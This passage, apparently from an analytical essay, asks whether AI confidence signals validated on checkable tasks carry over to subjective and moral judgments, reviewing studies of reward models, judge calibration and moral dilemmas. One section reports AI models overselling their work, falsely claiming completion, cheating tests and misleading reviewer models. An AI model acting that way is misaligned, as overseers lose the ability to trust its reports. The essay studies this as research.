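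Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is a poor example. Because people can judge writing reliably, developers can train models on it directly, with human feedback or the model's own criticism. This direct training explains models' writing skill better than practice on checkable tasks does. The reply removes one piece of evidence for broad generalization but does not show that generalization fails.

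Their more basic objection is that developers couldn't tell whether training on a checkable task had carried over to one they can't check. Suppose developers want a model that can design experiments to reveal whether another model is honest. They might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because predictions are easy to score. If those tests measure honesty badly, the model learns to predict the results of bad tests. To find out whether it had also learned to design good experiments, the developers would have to judge its designs, which they couldn't do in the first place.

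Leike is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike acknowledges that researchers at Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite devoting much of their 2025 work on supervising AI to them. But Leike suggests that developers could compensate by letting models try many ideas and keeping the ones that work, or by having models replicate the most interesting results many times.

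Jacob Pfau, who later co-wrote the AI Security Institute paper, objected in a comment on the essay that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. Closely related models would tend to make the same mistakes, so replication by the same model would repeat a shared mistake instead of exposing it. Pfau added that research involves fuzzy judgments throughout, down to the choice of what to plot, so nobody can isolate and check them. Pfau also expected that as models move beyond what people can do, their training will depend more on human preferences, which are a less reliable guide.

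Leike agreed that shared errors are a worry, but expected a period in which people still evaluate the important results and can adjust their instructions to get around the errors they find. Leike thought most of the small judgment calls don't matter much. To match human researchers, models also don't need to generalize far beyond human ability, so developers can collect examples from the researchers themselves. But Leike called performance on fuzzy tasks one of the plan's biggest weak points.

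These answers are reasonable for research, where a bad result often causes visible trouble later, but they help less with the promise. People can work around an error only once they have noticed it, and any ethical advisers who gave developers examples might undervalue strangers too. The point about small judgment calls does apply to advice, which contains dozens of choices about wording and order that hardly matter. A confidence signal could miss nearly all of them and still be useful, as long as it registered the one choice that decides the answer, such as how much weight to give the stranger's need.

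### Work that looks better than it is

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026) describes such mistakes in everyday use. Ryan Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't, mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program couldn't easily check.

Greenblatt also had separate copies of the model review the work, as a judge would. This helped, but the write-ups sometimes persuaded a reviewer that a failed project had succeeded, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that kind of cheating. Runs that involved cheating accomplished less but looked better, so the reviewers' ratings could reflect real progress surprisingly poorly. Greenblatt didn't measure the reviewers' confidence, but a judge that finds misleading work more convincing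 than honest work could easily be most confident in its worst judgments.

This is one person's experience with models that Anthropic has since replaced, on unusually demanding projects. The tasks that were hard to check were often hard in other ways too, so difficulty may explain part of the pattern. Misleading work also occurs in code. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports from April 2026 in which, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But people can count cheating in code, which lets developers train against it. Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that the problem will be much smaller within a year on tasks like those in the post, but thinks it will very likely remain where experts often disagree and checking is hardly easier than doing the work.

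One of Greenblatt's observations supports the transfer argument. When asked directly whether it had completed all its instructions, the model typically admitted at once that it hadn't, so the information about the failure was available. This is encouraging for mistakes that a model can recognize by comparing its work with its instructions, but a model that undervalues strangers has no instruction on how much their interests should count, so it can't check its advice in the same way.

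### How well do reward models judge writing?

Creative writing is useful for studying the effect of removing checkable mistakes. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres from poetry to advertising. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and a filter removed any with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the instructions. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair was included if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts were similar in length.

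The table shows how often seven reward models picked the text that the annotators preferred. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Writes out reasoning first? | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| AceMath-7B (trained for mathematics) | No | 46.8% (doubtful) | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% (doubtful) | 51.2% |
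| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The four conventional models averaged 52.7%. Two of the figures behind this average are suspect, because the paper gives AceMath and Skywork-Gemma identical English scores in seven of the eight genres and scores one point apart in the other. Two such different models are unlikely to match so closely, so at least one set of scores is probably a copying error. AceMath's 46.8% therefore doesn't prove that training on mathematics is useless for judging prose, and in Chinese AceMath had the second-highest score of the four. Leaving out both doubtful figures raises the average to 54.7%, which is still poor.

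Ying and colleagues describe the average as statistically indistinguishable from chance. That understates RM-Mistral's performance, since a model guessing on 1,200 pairs would score above 53% only about one time in fifty. The paper also emphasizes how widely scores vary between genres, with AceMath at 18.2% on Chinese poetry. But nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that there were only eleven poetry pairs and that AceMath got two of them right. The matching also didn't make the texts equally long. In English, the preferred texts varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones.

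Even so, the low scores fit the paper's explanation that reward models mainly learn to detect objective errors. This matters for premise 4. A confidence signal might have a good record because it falls whenever a judge overlooks a factual or grammatical mistake. When neither text in a pair has such mistakes, the signal has nothing to detect, but the judge may still be wrong about which text is better.

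### Why reasoning helps in one study and hurts in another

The model with the highest score in the table writes out its reasoning before it chooses, and Ying and colleagues suggest that judging subjective quality may require such reasoning. If so, premise 4 might hold, because a model that reasons before judging a poem can make mistakes in that reasoning, and a signal that works on proofs might detect them.

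Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, found the opposite: models that reasoned before choosing the better of two stories were less accurate. The stories came from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts, and the one with more upvotes counted as better. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers balanced the pairs for length and kept only those in which the winner had been posted later and so had less time to collect votes. They trained reward models on 43,827 pairs and tested them on 2,480 others. Conventional reward models and models that named the better story without reasoning first both reached 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for models that reasoned first.

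LitBench tests the effect of reasoning better than the writing study does, because it compared models trained on the same stories with and without reasoning. In the writing study, the three reasoning models also differed from the conventional ones in other ways. Two of them scored between 50.3% and 62.6%, much like the conventional models, so the third model's 81.8% can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Ying and colleagues also tested 14 general-purpose language models as judges. These averaged 53.9%, and the reasoning models among them did no better than the rest.

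The way the LitBench models learned to reason may explain much of their loss. They imitated explanations written by GPT-4.1, which agreed with the upvotes only 70% of the time when it judged the stories itself, so they may also have adopted its judgments. The labels differed as well. Annotators who score originality and style against written guidelines follow a process that a model can imitate step by step, whereas Reddit users often upvoted a surprising twist or a good joke, and step-by-step explanation is a poor way to judge whether a joke is funny.

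In the essay that reported little progress on fuzzy tasks, Leike similarly guesses that the ones with labels don't benefit from reasoning. People can label a story quickly because they respond to it quickly. A hard ethical decision may well benefit from reasoning, but good labels for it are much harder to get. If Leike is right, experiments on labeled fuzzy tasks will tend to miss those where a signal validated on proofs is most likely to work.

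Fein and colleagues also tested what happens when outputs are selected by score. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the team's best reward model scored them. Crowd workers preferred the highest-scoring story for a prompt 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41% of the time. The model had therefore learned something about what people like, but the gap is small for the best and worst of 64. Crowd workers may have different tastes from Reddit users, and the stories were of a new kind. Picking the top score out of 64 also selects stories that the model overrates as well as good ones, so its errors are more common among the outputs it scores highest.

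### When nobody has stated the standard

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, tested the same seven reward models on checkable and subjective tasks. Their results can therefore show whether a model that does well on checkable tasks also does well on subjective ones, which *Beyond Correctness* and *LitBench* can't. For the checkable tasks, they used RewardBench 2, which mostly tests whether models prefer correct answers. For the subjective tasks, they used some of the 10,794 everyday and creative questions they had collected from a website where users compare answers from two language models.

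The models' scores ranged from 59.0% to 84.1% on RewardBench 2, a spread of 25 points, but only from 60.0% to 68.7% on the subjective choices, a spread of 9. One model beat another by 12.8 points on RewardBench 2 but scored 0.2 points lower than it on the subjective choices. RewardBench 2 was still of some use as a guide, since the same three models scored highest on both. But those three belong to one series from one developer, and the order of the other four changed almost completely.

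Much of what counts as error here may be disagreement about what makes an answer good. Two annotators reviewed 50 of the comparisons and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them. Jia and colleagues then had GPT-4o read each pair and write reasons someone might prefer either answer, such as a taste for detail or for brevity. Given these reasons, a small language model picked the user's choice 86.2% of the time, up from 59.5% without them. Part of this gain arises because GPT-4o had read both answers before writing reasons that fit one of them. Still, the small model could often tell which answer suited the user's taste once it was told what that taste was.

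A confidence signal could reflect this kind of ignorance. If a judge doesn't know whether the mourners like plain or ornate poems, its confidence in either poem should be close to 50%, and asking the mourners would raise its confidence in one of them.

The experiment also revealed an error that would be harder to detect. When the reasons favored the answer the user had rejected, the small model followed them only 78.6% of the time, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 89.3%. Jia and colleagues think the models have absorbed the crowd's preferences and lean towards them even when told to use another standard. A bias shared by models from different companies wouldn't show up as disagreement between them. Training on stated reasons nearly removed the bias from the team's own reward models, but only because the researchers could compare each verdict with the reason they had supplied. They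 couldn't check the weight given to the stranger's need in the same way, because nobody can supply the correct weight.

### Low accuracy and honest uncertainty

A judge can be bad at choosing between poems and still be well calibrated. If it guesses on every pair and reports 50% confidence each time, its confidence matches its accuracy. Another judge with the same accuracy might report 95% each time, which would make it overconfident. The three writing studies report accuracy, which is the same for both judges, so low scores don't show that uncertainty estimates fail on subjective questions. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose better.

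Low accuracy limits how useful calibrated confidence can be. When there are only two options, a judge that picks the one it considers more likely to be right never has less than 50% confidence. If it is calibrated, its average confidence also equals its accuracy. A calibrated judge with 52.7% accuracy, the average for the conventional models in the writing study, could therefore be certain of at most about 5 verdicts in 100 and would have to guess on the other 95. Its AUROC would then be 0.55. A judge with the best reasoning model's 81.8% accuracy could be certain of 64 verdicts and guess on 36, for an AUROC of 0.89. The second judge's confidence could help someone choose a funeral poem, while the first judge would nearly always have to leave the choice to them.

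## Tests of confidence against human agreement

Unlike the studies of creative writing, a few studies test a judge's confidence on subjective questions. They count a verdict as right when it matches people's votes or ratings, so a good result supports trusting the confidence only as a forecast of opinion. These studies are still relevant to the transfer argument, because most subjective questions have nothing closer to an answer key than people's opinions.

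### One probe for correctness and preference

*Calibrating LLM Judges* comes closest to a direct test. A team at Meta had LLM judges reason about pairs of answers and pick the better one, then trained linear probes on the judges' activations to predict whether each verdict was right. Half of the 4,000 training examples paired a correct answer with a wrong one, on questions from fields such as mathematics, coding and science. The other half came from a website where users compare answers from two language models, and these verdicts counted as right if they matched the user's choice.

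The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for three of the judges on new pairs from the same two collections.

| Judge | Probe, correctness | Probe, preference | Stated confidence, correctness | Stated confidence, preference | Output consistency, correctness | Output consistency, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.075 | 0.093 | 0.174 | 0.166 | 0.154 | 0.143 |
| Llama 70B | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.131 | 0.121 | 0.202 | 0.223 |
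| Qwen 32B | 0.028 | 0.077 | 0.108 | 0.194 | 0.137 | 0.065 |

The probes were less well calibrated on preferences than on correctness, but they usually beat the alternatives on both. The exception was output consistency for Qwen on preferences, which did slightly better than the probe but took about ten times as much computation.

The team also tested the probes on two collections that the probes had not been trained on. On JudgeBench, which pairs correct answers with incorrect ones on hard questions, the Qwen probe had an error of 0.059, compared with 0.107 for stated confidence. On RewardBench, which leans towards chat and human preference, stated confidence did better, with an error of 0.027 compared with 0.106 for the probe. The Qwen judge was right on 94% of RewardBench pairs but had matched only 67% of the preference votes in the training collection. A probe trained on data where the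 judge is often wrong will be too cautious on an easier set. The team argues that it is better to be too cautious in fields such as medicine and law, where confident mistakes can do serious harm.

These are all calibration errors, which a probe could keep low by giving every verdict the same confidence. The transfer argument depends on discrimination, meaning that confidence is higher for correct verdicts than for wrong ones. The paper reports AUROC only for JudgeBench, where the Llama 70B probe scored 0.581 and stated confidence scored 0.580. The probe roughly halved the calibration error there but was no better at identifying wrong verdicts. The paper reports that verdicts with the highest probe confidence were more accurate than those with the highest stated confidence, which suggests some discrimination, but it gives no AUROC for preferences.

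More importantly, the probes had seen 2,000 preference votes during training. The experiment shows that one method, and even one probe, can work on both kinds of question when it has labels for both. It doesn't show that a probe trained only on correctness would work on preferences, because the paper includes no run with correctness labels alone.

### Training on correctness alone

Researchers could easily run the missing experiment by training one probe only on correctness labels from mathematics and code and another only on preference votes, then comparing their AUROCs on new preference votes. The probe trained on votes would provide a baseline for how much information about voters' choices a probe can extract, and the comparison would show how much of that information a probe can learn to extract from mathematics and code alone.

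Both answers in each test pair would need to be correct. People often prefer one answer because the other contains a mistake, so a probe could succeed on ordinary preference data just by detecting mistakes. Each pair would also need several votes, because no confidence signal can be used to predict which individual votes will go against the majority.

Searches found no study with this design. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model's confidence on mathematics alone and found better calibration on obscure facts, but those facts can also be checked. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a study of coding tasks, leaves the comparison between objective and subjective tasks to future work and suggests that calibration becomes ill-defined for writing and design.

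In the nearest substitute, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) fitted corrections to a judge's confidence on one subject and applied them to another. They used 13 judges and eight kinds of question, including school mathematics, code and summaries. They compared temperature scaling with Platt scaling, which can also shift all the confidence numbers up or down.

In 448 tests with eight small judges, a correction fitted on one subject was applied to another. Platt scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction 34% of the time, and temperature scaling did so 13% of the time. Fitting the temperature to 16 labeled answers from the new subject reduced the 13% to 9%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge tested, Platt scaling fitted on another subject did harm on average, while Platt scaling fitted to 16 answers from the new subject never did. Each subject had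 only 40 questions, so the individual results are noisy.

All the labels came from automatic checks, and Afrin and Shihab note that preferences between pairs of answers need their own calibration targets. But if 16 labels from the subject at hand are more useful than a record on another subject, a bookshop that wants to predict which poems its readers will prefer should collect a few votes from them instead of relying on calibration from mathematics.

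Even if a probe trained on correctness did predict preferences, it might be detecting whether the model endorses an answer, since models usually endorse their right answers. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated correctness from endorsement by constructing cases in which the model was confidently mistaken. In those cases, signals learned from correctness labels often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. This also happened on general-knowledge questions that were not used to fit the signals.

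A probe like this could predict preferences simply because models and voters tend to like the same answers. Lu could expose the problem because the right answers were known. Exposing it in advice about promises would require cases where the model's moral view was known to be wrong.

### Learning how people will split

A judge can learn to predict the full split of votes, the standard that Baan and colleagues propose, instead of the majority's choice. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges to predict this split for pairs of answers.

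One version of the judge learned from 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, and another learned by reinforcement from 50,000 pairs with one vote each. Single votes are enough because the reward, like RLCR's, uses the Brier score, so the judge's average reward is highest when it reports how people's votes split on a pair, even though it is never shown that split. With the same total number of votes, the best single-vote version beat both ten-vote versions, probably because it was trained on ten times as many pairs.

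Training reduced the ECE by 4% to 45% and the squared distance from the voters' split by 18% to 51%, compared with asking the untrained judges directly for a number. The gain in calibration is less certain against stronger alternatives. For the Qwen judge, the best trained version had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.15 for temperature scaling. For the Gemma judge it was 0.088, slightly worse than the 0.083 from temperature scaling, although the trained judge came closer to the voters' splits. Training also made the judges much less sensitive to the order of the answers. When the order was swapped, the Qwen judge kept its verdict 50% of the time before training and 90% afterwards.

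The voters in this experiment were copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash playing different characters, whose opinions may be more similar than those of real people because they all come from one model. The team also compared its judges' choices with those of human experts on another dataset, where the Gemma judge agreed with the majority 73% of the time and GPT-4 66%, but this comparison did not test the judges' confidence.

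Li and colleagues also conclude that training on preferences did not harm performance on objective tasks. The Gemma judge scored 46.6% on JudgeBench, slightly above Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the paper gives no score for the same judge before training, so we can't tell whether training helped or harmed it. The score also measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether confidence learned from votes would be useful in mathematics.

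There is some evidence that training on checkable tasks makes models worse at predicting disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek's reasoning models, which were rewarded in training for verifiably correct answers, with models built on the same base but trained with human feedback. The models predicted how annotators would divide over whether a post was hateful, what emotion it expressed or which of two chatbot replies was more helpful.

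On items where at least a third of the annotators disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models came closer than the other models to the actual split in 18% of comparisons. The figure was 62% on randomly chosen items, where people mostly agreed. Asking the other models to reason first improved their predictions on the contested items in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause. The paper's explanation is that rewarding a model for a single correct answer teaches it to look for one even when several views are reasonable.

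Most of these reasoning models were trained to imitate a larger one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. But the result is consistent with the CALIBER experiment, in which rewarding only right answers in mathematics worsened calibration in science, while adding rewards for honest confidence improved it. Researchers could test whether rewards for honest confidence also preserve a model's ability to recognize when people disagree.

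### Politeness, humor and interest rates

Social scientists use language models to measure qualities that depend on human judgment, such as how polite an email is or how funny a headline is. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) tested the confidence of eight models on 14 such qualities. The models rated each text from 0 to 100, and a rating counted as right if it fell within a set distance of the human rating, such as 10 points.

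Stated confidence was poorly calibrated, with average errors from 0.34 to 0.54. GPT-5-mini's ratings correlated most strongly with human ratings (0.61), but its calibration error was 0.47, so its agreement with people did not show that its confidence was reliable. The probabilities that the smaller models assigned to their ratings were better calibrated, with errors of about 0.2.

The team also showed how this can damage research. Using about 4,000 sentences from the minutes of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, they estimated how strongly rising prices were associated with a preference for higher interest rates. Human labels gave a coefficient of 0.086, and labels from GPT-5-nano gave 0.048. A careful researcher might try to improve the model's estimate by keeping only the sentences on which it was more than 90% confident, but this reduced the coefficient to 0.026, even further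 from the human figure. This is a single case, and discarding sentences can change an estimate in several ways.

Corrections fitted to a thousand human-labeled texts greatly reduced the calibration error. Platt scaling, for example, cut GPT-5-nano's error from 0.40 to 0.02. But the corrected confidence scores were all close to the model's average success rate, so they were little help in deciding which ratings to doubt. The original scores probably held little of this information either, though the team blames the correction for destroying it. A correction that only rescales the scores keeps the ratings in the same order, and if high-confidence ratings were hardly more accurate than low-confidence ones, well-calibrated scores have to be close together.

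*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports that, on six sets of preference data, knowing each judge's overall reliability improved predictions of people's choices. The researchers also weighted the comparisons using more than ten indicators of difficulty, but this made practically no difference. The indicators came from outside the judges, so this didn't test the judges' own confidence, but it suggests that it is hard to predict where a verdict will depart from people's preferences.

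### Confidence on moral dilemmas

In 2023 Nino Scherrer and colleagues gave language models a large set of moral scenarios, some with an obvious answer and some ambiguous. The models mostly agreed with people on the obvious ones, but many split their answers almost evenly between the two options on the ambiguous ones. This was encouraging because nobody had trained those models to recognize hard moral questions.

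*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* retested the ambiguous dilemmas on 22 models, asking each question 60 times in varied forms. In one dilemma, killing a gang's leader is the only way to save hostages. Unlike earlier models, the newer ones mostly gave firm answers, usually in favor of following the moral rule.

The researchers also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People were fairly evenly divided on 60% of these dilemmas, with 30% to 70% choosing each option. The Claude 4.5 and GPT models were that divided on at most 20%. Some small, older models were divided about as often as people, but apparently not for the same reasons. When the researchers sorted each dilemma into "break the rule", "keep the rule" or "divided", two of these models matched the human result only 30% to 35% of the time, about what random guessing would achieve. Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, came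 closest to being divided as often as people while also agreeing reasonably well with them.

The paper suggests that the newer models are firm because training on human preferences penalizes answers that don't commit to anything. If so, developers have removed a useful signal by giving people the decisive answers they like. Twenty dilemmas is a small sample, and the survey asked people for their immediate intuitions, but other studies point the same way:

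- Russo (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas. The models reproduced human judgments only where people largely agreed, and the match got much worse as disagreement grew. Giving the models profiles of the values that people had cited improved the match by 64%.
- *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked who should receive a donated organ. People often declined to choose when the considerations were closely balanced, and the models very rarely did.

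Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts that varied more across repeated runs were also more likely to change under rewording, with a correlation of 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. But most of what makes a verdict fragile doesn't show up in repeated runs.

### Controversy and moral error

A model can be confident where people are divided without being overconfident. People were once divided about whether the Earth moves, and those who were sure that it does were right. If there is a correct answer about whether to kill the gang's leader, a judge with good reasons for that answer could be justified in being confident, whatever the survey results.

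The opposite case, in which most people agree but are wrong, is more worrying. If 95 of 100 people think the woman should keep her promise because they give the stranger's need too little weight, a judge that predicts opinion perfectly will give her the wrong advice with 95% confidence, and the tests in this section would still score it well. Success in these tests is evidence that a signal is sensitive to controversy, which is different from being sensitive to moral error.

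Agreement and correctness may still be connected. When careful people consider a question independently and reach the same answer, the simplest explanation is often that the answer is right. A signal that predicts their agreement would then indirectly predict correctness. This is a serious argument, and we treat expert agreement this way in most other fields.

How much a test against human agreement proves depends on how often the judges are wrong together. If three careful judges each have an 80% chance of being right about a moral question, and their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is right 98% of the time and a two-to-one majority is right 80% of the time, so agreement is very informative. If a shared prejudice makes all three wrong on one question in ten, and nothing else changes, a unanimous verdict is right 81% of the time and a two-to-one majority is still right 80% of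 the time, so nearly all of the difference disappears. If the prejudice affects one question in five, unanimous verdicts are right only 66% of the time, and a confidence signal that predicts agreement will be higher for the verdicts that are less likely to be right.

| Questions on which all three are wrong together | Unanimous verdicts that are right | Two-to-one verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
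| None | 98% | 80% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 80% |
| 1 in 5 | 66% | 80% |

Agreement is therefore better evidence when it comes from people whose prejudices differ. If both the woman's friend and the stranger thought she should go to the hospital, the friend's opinion would count for more, because the friend stands to lose by it. Li and colleagues cite research showing that even qualified people disagree partly because they define problems differently or apply different values. When people who differ in these ways agree, a shared prejudice is less likely to be the reason.

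The votes in these experiments seldom have that quality. Many came from website users choosing between two chatbot answers, from a language model playing characters, or from survey participants giving their first reactions. A defender of the reply would need a test whose answer key came from people who had heard the main arguments on both sides and had different interests in the outcome.

Even attentive readers may not agree often enough to provide a standard for testing confidence. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators read 100 everyday dilemmas with the consequences of each choice written out. Their agreement on which action was preferable was weak, at 0.32 to 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on what would be best for the person described in the dilemma was 0.92. A panel like this could help test a judge's confidence that the stranger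 would be better off with an interpreter, but it would be much less help in testing confidence about whether the woman should break her promise in order to provide one.

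## Partial checks, and uses of uncertainty that need less than full transfer

Votes can be used to check claims about people's opinions. Many other tasks have right answers, but the answers arrive late, take a lot of work to find, or can only be recognized by a few people. Some of these tasks are much more like value judgments than proofs are, so success on them would support the argument for transfer better than success on many more proofs. How much support someone needs depends on how they plan to use the confidence numbers.

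### Checks that come closer to value judgments

In the easiest check, which uses ordinary answer keys, an engineer fits a confidence estimate on every subject except law, tests it on law, and then repeats this with each of the other subjects left out in turn. The worst result matters more than the average, because nobody knows which subject questions about promises will resemble. Ordering the subjects by how hard they are to check also helps. If AUROC falls from 0.80 on algebra to 0.72 on chemistry and 0.61 on history, the engineer should expect the estimate to be of little use on questions about promises. If AUROC stays near 0.75 throughout, the estimate is probably fairly general, though it might still work only on subjects that have answer keys.

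A more demanding check uses tasks that experts can judge and other people can't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest these as stand-ins for tasks that nobody can judge. Developers could train a reward model on laypeople's ratings of medical advice, then have doctors decide which of the model's ratings were wrong. Suppose the laypeople consistently overrate advice that sounds reassuring. The doctors' labels would show whether the model is less confident when it rates such advice. Lower confidence would support premise 4, because the signal would have detected an error that the raters shared. This check is difficult to apply to ethics because people don't agree on who the experts are.

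Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing models on research projects that finished after the models' training data ends. The model reads a team's notes and code from partway through the project, then judges whether an odd result is a mistake or suggests what the team should try next. Reasonable researchers might have disagreed at the time, but later work has settled some of these questions. Success would show that confidence can track error on fuzzy judgments. However, the later results cover only what the team tried, so they seldom show whether a different suggestion would have worked.

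Forecasts that resolve later are the closest check on strategic advice. A system that advises the small publisher can forecast autumn sales, and in winter anyone can compare the forecast with the accounts. Advice also depends on what a decision would change, which is harder to check. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, explain why pairs of ordinary forecasts can mislead. A forecaster might expect 300,000 deaths from an epidemic if the government requires masks and 250,000 if it doesn't. The forecaster need not think that masks kill people, because governments are more likely to require masks when an epidemic is severe. Asking what would happen if the government required masks immediately and everything else stayed the same addresses the effect of the policy, but no later event fully answers that question.

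A good forecasting record would therefore be evidence about the predictions in strategic advice, and weaker evidence about the advice's causal claims. It would provide little evidence about whether the publisher should care more about sales or the poems.

### When the answer key is wrong

Even tasks with definite answers can have bad answer keys. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less, and few physicists could attempt more than a fraction of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each.

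At first Astra seemed to have done worse. But when the team asked the specialists about several apparent mistakes, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these, Astra's answers were right in every case. Two other problems didn't fully specify their conventions, so the team changed the key to accept more than one answer.

Errors like these distort tests of confidence. Suppose a judge gives each of Astra's 50 answers 98% confidence, and the original key wrongly rejects four of the 49 right ones. The key then counts 45 as right, or 90%, so the judge looks 8 points overconfident even though its confidence is exactly right. A developer who lowered the judge's confidence to match the key would make it less accurate. The problem grows as models improve, because a larger share of their apparent mistakes are then mistakes in the key. Rechecking only the disagreements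 also misses answers that repeat the specialist's own mistake, because those answers match the key.

The physicists could settle each disagreement by redoing the calculation. If a system and a panel of raters disagree about the woman's promise, the system might be right and the panel wrong, but nobody can check this by redoing a calculation.

Chandra and colleagues also point to a harder test in the same subject. Physicists roughly agree on which research problems are interesting, and in the team's experience, AI agents asked to propose problems dwell on details that people find dull. The team hasn't measured this, but researchers could ask a model how confident it is that a problem is worth pursuing and compare its answers with the views of several specialists.

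### Asking people to predict each other

Some methods score judgments without an answer key. In the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method scores predictions for accuracy, and scores each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual vote share to its predicted share.

Suppose 40% of readers choose the ornate poem, but readers had predicted 25%. Readers who chose it score ln(40/25) = 0.47, and those who chose the plain poem score ln(60/75) = −0.22. People tend to treat their own reaction as evidence of how others will react, so a reader who likes the ornate poem expects it to be more popular than other readers expect. That reader should therefore expect an honest answer to score best. The method gives readers a reason to answer honestly, but their answers can still be wrong.

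Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use the same information to look for the right answer. Their rule is to pick the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say "yes". Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered, so on average people overestimate the share of "yes" answers, and "no" is more popular than predicted.

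The paper proves that votes and confidence alone can't always reveal the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. The proof uses two idealized questions, one modeled on Philadelphia and one on Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | No | Yes |
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
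| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the share saying yes | 81% | 42% |

Any formula that uses only the votes and the confidence must give the same answer to both questions, so it gets one of them wrong. The same limitation applies to a formula that combines only the verdicts and stated confidence of several AI judges. The predictions distinguish the two cases, because "yes" got fewer votes than predicted for Philadelphia and more than predicted for Columbia.

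On 490 questions about state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the questions with confidence ratings, it made 24.2% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting. The art questions look closest to aesthetic judgment, but the right answer was the painting's market price.

Prelec and colleagues suggest using the rule for artistic merit and for legal and historical disputes, where nobody can look up the answer. Their proof assumes that people's votes depend on which answer is true. More people would call Philadelphia the capital if it were, but it is much less clear that more people would side with the stranger if strangers' needs did count for more. If people would vote the same way whatever the moral truth is, a surprisingly popular verdict is no more likely to be right than any other.

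Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say. Karger and colleagues give the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful work. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works carefully, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, their best strategy is to work carefully too.

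Karger and colleagues tested the method by asking 1,284 people to predict quantities such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, all of which became known within four weeks. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win them for matching a panel of expert forecasters, and a third had its prizes drawn at random. On a scale where lower is better, the typical error was almost the same in the accuracy group (−0.53) and the matching group (−0.52), and higher in the random group (−0.34). The matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group on a second measure, which used the whole range of values each person thought possible.

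In August 2020, two separate teams of forecasters with strong records estimated how many deaths each of 13 COVID-19 policies would prevent. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total US COVID-19 deaths for the year, which could be checked later. Their combined estimate was 280,000, and the actual figure was about 379,000. The forecasters had given a total that high roughly a one in four chance, so this miss alone doesn't discredit the method. But two teams can agree on a mistaken ranking if they read the same news and epidemiological models. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose the same method for long-range scenarios in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*.

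### Verdicts that can't all be true

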